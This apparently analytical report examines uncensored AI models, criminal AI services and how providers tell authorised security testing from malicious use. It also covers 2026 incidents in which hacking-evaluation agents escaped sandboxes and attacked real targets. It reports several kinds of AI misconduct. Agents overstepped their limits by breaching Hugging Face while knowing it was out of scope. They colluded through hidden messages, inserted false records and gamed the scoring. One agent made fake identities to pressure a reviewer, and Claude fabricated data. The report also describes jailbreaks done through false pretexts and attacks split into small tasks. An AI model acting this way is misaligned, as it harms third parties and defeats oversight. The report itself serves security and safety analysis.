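Each study began by searching model names, tags and descriptions. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and also for "roleplay", which describes how people use a model rather than whether it refuses requests, so the count may include some ordinary storytelling models. 10a Labs used 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 excluded 30% as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions against human judgement.

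Search terms also miss uncensored models with vague descriptions. Lin and colleagues could not test every model, because Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 and each would have taken at least ten minutes to install. Instead, they looked at which models and datasets each model was built from. For example, a model with no safeguards that is trained further on data with all refusals removed is probably still uncensored, even if its description doesn't say so. The researchers trained a classifier on 2,436 labelled models and the links between them, then applied it to 17,104 candidates.

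The classifier matched the labels 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for simple keyword matching. But the labels came from tags, directories and descriptions, so this score doesn't measure how the models behave. To test their behaviour, the researchers sent harmful requests to a sample of the models. The 84 supposedly uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, and 22 censored ones answered 23%. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%.

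Lin and colleagues also define "uncensored" more broadly, as having no proper safeguards. Their count therefore includes base models, which have learned language but were never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model. The ten most popular models account for about 47% of all downloads, based on the published average. The paper's large download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

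Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, not many more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model with its safeguards intact. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each week may download it 52 times a year.

### Whether the models comply

Sokhansanj chose 20 modified models and five unmodified ones and gave each 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, a figure from an earlier draft.) GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 its grades almost always matched Sokhansanj's on whether a model had complied.

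The 80% figure is good evidence that models labelled "uncensored" usually are, but it isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories because the sample wasn't random. The selection favoured large, recent models and aimed to cover the main model families.

Small models complied about as readily as large ones, although FAR.AI's chemistry tests showed that they have less knowledge. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The number of models capable enough for serious security work is probably far lower than the totals.

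### What people build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Nine applications were dedicated malware generators. One family of models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because it was especially easy to install. Developers were also creating applications much faster by mid-2025, months before the jump in new models. The number of uncensored models is therefore a poor guide to how much people use them.

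10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It reported no category for harmless applications, although a document summariser would seem to belong in one. "Explicitly malicious" covered programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware generation, as well as content that exploits the missing safeguards. Even if every cybersecurity tool and malware generator fell into this group, at least 145 of the 411 would be other kinds of application.

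The 25% is also hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' findings from the same site. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing projects by hand and identified 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) to be malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories and none for hacking. The two studies used different definitions and covered different periods, and 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI model. I don't put much weight on either percentage.

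Security work is a small part of what uploaders advertise. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found, 413 (about 4%) had descriptions mentioning offensive cybersecurity, while 3,446 (30%) mentioned sexual role-play. Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums.

### Why code does not reveal permission

Suppose two people download the same program for finding weak passwords, with the same model and description. One has a contract to test a hospital's network, and the other wants to rob the hospital. The contract distinguishes the two uses, but neither GitHub nor Hugging Face sees it.

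A tool's description can't establish whether its author or users are malicious. A criminal can call a program educational, and honest penetration testers routinely describe their work as "hacking" or "offensive security". Advertising a tool as a malware generator does reveal something about the author's intentions, but someone who downloads it may be an analyst who wants to learn how to detect its output.

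These surveys also miss the most careful users. A security team that runs an altered model on isolated machines has no reason to publish its code, so it won't appear in any count of applications.

### Why removing a model achieves little

If Hugging Face deletes an original model, the repackaged copies stay up under other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues also found copies of 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other platforms. They reported their findings to Hugging Face and the other five platforms, and two of the smaller ones promised to improve their services.

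In May 2025, one platform changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 image models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face.

Removal could have more effect if it targeted the accounts that repackage the models. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies in the 10a Labs data, while the originals came from at least 1,055 producers. One of the three, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Without such accounts, casual users would have more trouble finding a version that runs on their computers. But defenders who rely on the same copies would lose them too, and others could take over the repackaging because it is largely automated.

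### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Hugging Face does not ban uncensored models as such. Its policy prohibits malicious code and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The word "designed" matters because a model that never refuses can help with an attack even if nobody built it for that purpose. The company can also restrict content outside the listed categories case by case, and ConductAtlas points out that the clause allowing this sets no criteria.

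In practice, enforcement depends heavily on users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company prefers to let users and authors resolve conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". This may work for a licence dispute, but it is less suited to a dangerous model because a public complaint also draws attention to it.

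Hugging Face enforces its policy less actively than one statistic suggests. Lin and colleagues report that it had flagged 16.5% of the models they studied as violating the policy, based on a "Not For All Audiences" label. That label is closer to an age rating than a finding of misconduct. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a way to help users avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for.

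In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same developer still had other models on the site, marketed as "unrestricted" or "abliterated". Other developers' models marketed for offensive security also remained, including one whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware, so the company does not seem to have applied a consistent rule even against models marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

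A rule based on marketing is easy to evade, because a developer can upload the same parameters under a blander name. It can also affect people it shouldn't, because offensive security includes authorised testing. But the company has little else to base a rule on. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and the company can't tell from the files what anyone will do with them.

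### Companies that sell to defenders

Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models, of which ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Two companies had developed their own models for offensive security and put them into commercial services. One presents its product as an aid for software security teams, but the researchers also found it mentioned on underground forums. Both companies displayed sample requests for help with attacks on their home pages.

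Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs describes any identity checks by these sellers, though neither study was designed to find them. The payment methods suggest that many sellers know little about their customers. About 35% of the 52 applications sold credits, 37% sold subscriptions and the rest were free. A card payment may reveal a customer's name, but not whether the customer's client has agreed to a test. Buyers also have reason to check the seller, because 25 of the 52 applications used at least one model whose licence did not allow commercial use.

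10a Labs profiles a larger company that offers 144 AI models to the general public, some of them uncensored. The company commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known independent developer and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. At least 77 projects on GitHub use either that model or the company's service, including cybersecurity tools and an imitation of a chatbot sold to criminals.

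Cutting off a customer who misused the commissioned model would achieve little, because the model was public and other users had posted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face.

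## Telling authorised testing from malicious use

A request to a hosted model for a program that collects the passwords saved on a computer could come, in the same words, from a penetration tester, a criminal, or an incident responder who needs to know which passwords an intruder took. The request is no better evidence of whether the user has permission than the code on GitHub or Hugging Face is. But unlike those sites, the model's provider can watch what the user does next.

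### An espionage campaign disguised as a security test

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

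The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that could not see the wider operation. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

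The group stood out for how it had Claude link techniques into a complete attack with little human help. Its tools didn't show that it was malicious, because most were open-source programs that penetration testers also use. The range of its techniques didn't show this either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned and found that it used 30 kinds of technique, about as many as dozens of actors whom Anthropic rated as medium risk.

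According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. That speed is a sign of automation, but an authorised automated test can be just as fast. Other behaviour is much harder to explain as testing. Claude sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, and the operators apparently handed their access to other teams for longer-term use. But a provider will usually get evidence like this only after the break-in.

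Anthropic has not named the victims, published the operators' requests, or said how much activity triggered detection or how long the campaign had been running by then. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published threshold would tell attackers how much they could do unnoticed. But it also means outsiders can't work out how many honest testers the same detection system would flag. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so it can't rule out that the group also used other models.

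### Services sold to criminals

Criminals who don't want to deceive a model themselves can buy access to one that complies. *Malla* (2024), a study of these services, found that sellers either misuse the public interfaces of hosted models or run uncensored ones. Of two services that security companies examined in 2026, one appears to misuse hosted models and the other to run an uncensored one.

The first is Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found advertised on a hacking forum in August. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. When its researchers asked for a simple piece of malware, they received source code but did not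 run it, so nobody has shown that the malware works. The advertised price was $35 to $75 a month on the forum and about $22 to $47 on the service's own website.

The second, Kriminal, costs from $12.99 a month, and its seller denies that it is a jailbreak of another company's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concludes that it is one. The website's code listed xAI's Grok as the main model, and the service identified itself as Grok when ThreatDown's researchers asked. Both pieces of evidence come from the seller's own product, but a seller who denies reselling has little reason to plant them. The code also lists Claude. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, points out that this link rests on the code alone, which doesn't show how Kriminal got access.

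Kriminal's seller advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if these figures are true, they amount to only about eight messages per user.

Who can stop a service depends on which of the two kinds it is. If the seller jailbreaks a hosted model, the model's provider can block the jailbreak or close the account. But the provider may not notice the misuse, because it sees the seller's account and not the customers behind it. ThreatDown adds that each of Kriminal's suppliers sees only its own part of the business. A payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what it was for. If the seller runs an altered open-weight model, there may be no model provider to intervene, and the original developer can't restore the refusals with an update. Stopping the service is then up to web hosts, payment companies and the police.

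Sellers also use the language of legitimate testing. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a Russian-speaking actor who built a commercial penetration-testing product on jailbroken Claude models. Conversely, Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum member who recommended a freely available AI assistant for penetration testers to people who wanted to misuse it.

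### Five signals and three people

A hypothetical case shows what a provider can and can't find out. A clinic's online booking system has a known flaw, and three people use identical words to ask a hosted model for a program that demonstrates that the flaw exposes patient records. One is a tester the clinic has hired. Another is a student who has installed the same booking software on a laptop, with made-up patients. The third is a criminal pretending to be the tester.

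The provider could use five signals to judge the request.

| Signal | Who can check it | How it can mislead | Honest users it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Nobody, from the text alone | Anyone can type it | People who don't explain their work, or whose explanation sounds suspicious |
| Verified identity | The provider, or a company that checks documents for it | Stolen accounts; real people with bad intentions | Students, independent researchers, people without accepted documents |
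| Owner's consent | The owner of the target | Forged contracts; real contracts for other systems | People testing their own copies; responders who can't wait |
| Behaviour over time | The provider, for activity on its service | Work spread over several accounts or providers | Testers running large automated tests |
| What the output would enable | The provider, from the request | Attacks split into harmless-looking parts | Testers who need a working exploit |

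**Stated purpose** doesn't help the provider tell the three people apart, because they all say that the work is authorised. The refusal studies found that saying so can make a model more willing to help, make it less willing or have no effect. The espionage group got a model to help by giving a false purpose.

Verifying a user's identity is better than simply accepting a claim of authorisation, because authorised testers still pass and criminals have to do more than type a sentence. However, a student whose work puts nobody's real records at risk may fail if the provider requires users to have an employer.

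A criminal who takes over the tester's account also passes the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign using stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Another criminal defeated identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and tricked people into completing real checks, which the criminal then exploited. There is no obvious reason why AI companies' own checks would be immune to these methods.

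Knowing who someone is also reveals little about their intentions. One extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group did normal security research, looking for flaws in security products in its own laboratory, but it also targeted about fifty organisations. An identity check on the two students might have found nothing wrong.

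**The owner's consent** is the clearest way to tell the tester from the impostor, if the provider asks the clinic directly. In this case a phone call would expose the impostor, though what counts as valid consent is partly a legal question. A document from the user is much weaker evidence. One criminal in Anthropic's report kept a scope file for each target, as a professional tester might.

However, phone calls are slow, and providers can't make one for every request. An incident responder may need help at night, when nobody with authority is available. A malware analyst has no target whose owner could give permission. The student doesn't need the clinic's consent either, and a provider that insisted on it would refuse a harmless request.

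Behaviour would eventually distinguish all three. The tester works on one clinic's system and writes a report, the student stays on the laptop, and the criminal copies every record and moves on to the next clinic. But the provider sees this behaviour only if the model carries out the work. If the criminal runs the finished program elsewhere, the provider may see only one request.

Monitoring also produces many false alarms when criminals are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10,000 penetration-testing customers, of whom 20 are criminals, and that its monitoring flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of the honest customers. It would flag 18 criminals and about 100 honest testers, so roughly 85% of the flagged customers would be honest. Banning them all automatically would harm many of the people the provider wants to help.

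### Judging a request by its content

The remaining signal is what the output would enable, which doesn't depend on who is asking. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should base refusals on this signal because they can't reliably infer intentions. As evidence, the paper describes a test in which three leading models were asked to collect passwords from a company's online storage and erase the records of doing so. The models refused when the request came with one introduction and complied when the same task came with another.

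Their framework, which they developed with security practitioners over repeated rounds of revision, rates each request on five dimensions:

- Offensive Action Contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out, from almost nothing to nearly all of it.
- Offensive Risk: how much harm the attack could do, taking into account how far it could spread, whether the victim could recover and how likely anyone is to notice.
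- Technical Complexity: how much expertise the answer contains, from a non-expert's to that of a specialist with ten or more years' experience.
- Defensive Benefit: how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users: how often honest users ask for this kind of help.

The dimensions can separate requests that older classifications treat as the same. For example, standard catalogues of attack techniques use the same category for making a program start automatically on a Windows computer and on network equipment. Administrators often need to do this on Windows computers. Doing it on network equipment is rarer, takes more skill and is harder for defenders to detect, so Linder and colleagues rate it as riskier.

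The framework leaves providers to decide which requests to answer. Linder and colleagues offer three example policies. The strictest allows an answer only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, and they acknowledge that this would block many legitimate requests. The other two policies use all five dimensions.

The clinic request might reasonably be rated as contributing meaningfully to an attack, posing medium risk, involving a practitioner's level of skill, offering moderate defensive benefit and being fairly uncommon among legitimate users. The model would answer a request with these ratings under the most permissive of the three example policies and refuse it under the other two. Whichever policy the provider chooses, the tester, the student and the impostor all get the same result.

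The framework doesn't consider who is asking, which is both its main strength and its main weakness. Impostors gain nothing by lying about who they are, and students aren't disadvantaged by having no employer. But when a tester with a signed contract and a criminal make the same request, the provider has to either refuse both or help both. Judging by identity avoids that choice when the check works, but fails badly when somebody steals an approved account.

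Ignoring stated intentions altogether would also be a mistake. It makes more sense to count an admission of bad intent against the user but give little credit for a claim of good intent. A person who announces a plan to rob a clinic has given the provider useful information, and refusing that person does not harm honest users.

The ratings are less objective than the categories suggest. People assigned them by hand, and the experts sometimes disagreed, for example over how much skill one data-theft task required. Linder and colleagues call the ratings of how often legitimate users make a request "highly subjective" because experts rely on their own experience, and they recommend using collected data instead. They illustrate the framework with examples but do not measure how many attackers it would stop or how many defenders it would hinder.

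The espionage campaign shows a more serious limit of the framework, which rates one request at a time. Each of the group's requests may have contributed little to an attack. Linder and colleagues accept this and call their framework "necessary but not sufficient". A provider would also have to monitor a user's behaviour to see what the requests add up to.

They also suggest considering the user's identity along with the content of the request, so that verified users get a more permissive policy than anonymous ones. In the clinic case, the tester could get the program, while the student might get a partial answer, such as an explanation of the flaw. The impostor would need to steal or fake an identity first. For the most dangerous requests, a provider could also check with the target's owner, since few people would have to wait for this check.

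### What threat reports leave out

Most of the evidence about how criminals pass for testers comes from reports by companies that caught them. Criminals whose disguise worked are missing from these reports, so they can't show how often a disguise fails. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse".

Larger samples have the same problem. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, and chose them because there was enough detail about their activities to classify. The sample therefore probably underrepresents accounts that did little before the ban or hid what they were doing. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous work with AI, but acknowledge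 that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The figures don't show why the number is low. Attackers may rarely want help with this, Claude may often refuse to give it, or Anthropic may be worse at spotting it.

There is little evidence of private use of open-weight models, because no provider monitors it. Forums fill only some of the gap. ReliaQuest, a security company, found that most criminals on the forums it reviewed were not building their own models, and preferred to manipulate mainstream ones or switch to uncensored open-weight ones. But Sophos warns that some criminals may stay off the forums and experiment quietly. Sophos also did not validate many of the claims it collected, and sellers have reason to exaggerate. The same caution applies to *‘MessiahGPT’ AI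 Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026), which reports the security company Trellix's findings about what a service promises its customers.

The companies that publish these reports also have products to sell. In an advertisement at the end of its analysis of Kriminal, ThreatDown tells readers that they have six months to prepare for AI-driven cybercrime. Anthropic reports finding no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic could also have missed some misuse. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, and few others have access to the data.

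None of these reports compares attackers with legitimate testers, which is their most important omission for judging authorisation. A sample of banned accounts can show that many attackers behave in a certain way, but not how many legitimate testers do the same. To find out, a provider could take a random sample of all accounts that do security work, including those it never suspected, and have reviewers check which had permission.

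## Testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards off, when the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By early August, the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular had also found models acting against real targets during tests.

### From a benchmark to Hugging Face

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model is given a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI (2026) ran the tests without its production filters and with "reduced cyber refusals", to measure the most the models could do. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps on their own in sandboxes with no direct internet access.

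The sandboxes were linked to an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited flaws in that service and reached the internet on 8 July. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers. They also obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

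The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through the package service, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither was a helpful-only model, so some trained refusals presumably remained. It is unclear how many the research model had, because OpenAI redacted some details of its training from METR's report.

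The agents did not need the break-in to cheat. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read the published paper on the benchmark and inferred that a checker would disqualify improperly obtained answers. OpenAI was not running such a checker, so the agents could have submitted the data and passed.

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. But in METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest, about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. These shares are rough because an AI model classified the agents and METR did not check the results closely.

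The agents did less damage than their level of access would suggest. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to Fortune (2026), most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, and the agents ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face still rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover benchmark code from real malware.

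### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents had been misusing the package service since the spring. On 26 May they used it to reach the internet during training. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

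A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

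Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its tests again. On 20 July, the two companies compared their findings and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source on 21 July.

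The Decoder points out that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The delay was nearly eight weeks if counted from the internet access in May.

### Hosted models blocked the investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading hosted models. The work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Using AI reduced the analysis time from the usual days to hours, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company's systems.

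Hugging Face names the developer's own release of GLM-5.2 and does not report using an abliterated version. That fits *CyberDualEval*, in which the newer GLM 5.3 never refused. The case is a good reason to have a capable open-weight model ready before an emergency, but it is not evidence that defenders need one with its refusals removed.

The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but others used it as one. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged in the middle of an incident.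 This is a fair complaint, although Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face also hasn't named the providers or said how many requests they blocked, so the case can't show how often this happens.

METR's investigators had the same problem a few weeks later when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records. OpenAI's filters interfered until the company gave them access to the model without the filters, which METR calls "crucial". So a provider can remove the obstacle for people it knows, but METR's team was working on OpenAI's premises, while Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access programme. SANS would not rely on such arrangements in an emergency and says the fallback should be a tested model.

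The developer of the models used in the attack had switched off their safeguards. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its disclosure, and assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The incident therefore shows what leading models can do without their usual safeguards, but it is weak evidence of what criminals can obtain.

### Two more tests that reached real targets

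On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both at outside organisations that were testing its models with reduced safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into simulated networks. The institute had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

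In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve the code. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that a different developer's agent had left in public, and tried to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

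The figures imply that Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. This doesn't establish that Mythos 5 is generally more likely to do so. One of its agents left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents treated their targets as real and when they treated them as part of the exercise.

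In the incident at Irregular, the company told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. One model's target was a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website, so the model broke into the real website. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI reports that Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

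### Missing refusals, instructions, isolation and training

The three tests differed in ways that help to separate the possible causes.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Production filters off | Developers' filters off | Reduced |
| Instructions | Use one specified flaw in one target | Attack the named networks; no rules on using the internet | Attack a fictional target; no internet access |
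| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | On by design | On by mistake |

Safeguards were reduced in all three tests, so the lack of refusals may have contributed to each incident. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a commercial product's software and system prompt.

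This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that refusals would have prevented the attack. OpenAI changed the software and the system prompt together, and describes some of these experiments as preliminary. The system prompt it cites encourages a model to stay within bounds, which is different from refusing to hack, since a good penetration tester hacks within bounds.

OpenAI also reports that its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. However, the task is to write exploits, so the filters would have blocked the permitted work too and made the test useless. OpenAI has a review system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. It reports that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. Testers could keep a check like this on while the refusals are off.

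Agents attacked Hugging Face even though their instructions limited them to one flaw. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

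At AISI, the instructions probably mattered more. The agents knew which networks to attack, but nobody had told them not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so that mistake can't be the whole cause. At Irregular, the instructions were wrong about the internet, which gave the model good reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

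Weak isolation is the clearest cause, because none of these agents could have harmed outsiders without a route to the internet. OpenAI's agents also shared one package service, which let them both escape and cooperate. But weak isolation doesn't explain why the agents attacked real targets after recognising that this was out of scope.

Training may explain this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that it had rewarded similar shortcuts. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, exploited a flaw in the setup to access the original, copied it and received full credit. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on. This is consistent with rewards teaching the behaviour, but OpenAI did not train a comparable model without those rewards to check.

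Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If so, since only 22% of tasks remained unsolved, models must have "solved" some impossible ones by another route, which OpenAI's scoring would not have detected.

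### How far each investigation can go

Only OpenAI could examine the research model's training, so no outside party could check its account of the rewards. OpenAI was also investigating itself, and although it published the warnings it had missed, it has an interest in showing that its commercial products would have behaved better.

METR's report is better evidence of what the agents did and wrote. METR took no payment and had more than 70,000 messages and files to work from, as well as the agents' records. But its team had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training and the company's planned fixes. METR therefore can't confirm OpenAI's claims about production safeguards, though it thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

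The evidence also has weaknesses. The agents deliberately inserted false entries into roughly 7% of their records, though all the insertions METR found were small experiments. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but is not confident it would have noticed. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

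Neither investigation tested the four causes separately. Doing so would mean running the same tasks in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time: the filters, the wording about scope, the share of impossible tasks, or the model's training. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

### Changes to containment, monitoring and notification

OpenAI's August report describes how the company is tightening security on its research systems. Technical controls now bar high-risk tests from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service. These tests must also run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to escape them. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that tests share.

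OpenAI has also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if it had, somebody would still have had to stop the test, and in June the staff who received an alert let it continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

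AISI had given its agents internet access by default in this kind of test, and now requires staff to justify it each time. It is adding monitoring that can block actions while a test runs, because its general security system detected the agents only on 28 July, three days after the activity began. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, which should make agents less likely to look for illegitimate ones without making the tests less realistic.

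Notification practices have changed less. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the day it formed them, but AISI did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions until 3 August, six days after discovering them. In August OpenAI was still working out who decides when to notify affected parties, and it promised to review its rules for outside testers, including how quickly they must report incidents and when they must stop a test. Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards to its test environment and began writing guidance for other testers. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

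## Verified-access programmes for defenders

A provider can reduce refusals for one customer without giving anyone an uncensored model, because it keeps the weights and decides what each account may do. It can relax its filters for approved accounts, which leaves the model's trained refusals in place, or it can train a more permissive version and host it only for those accounts. OpenAI does both, while Anthropic's programme mainly relaxes the filters.

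### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

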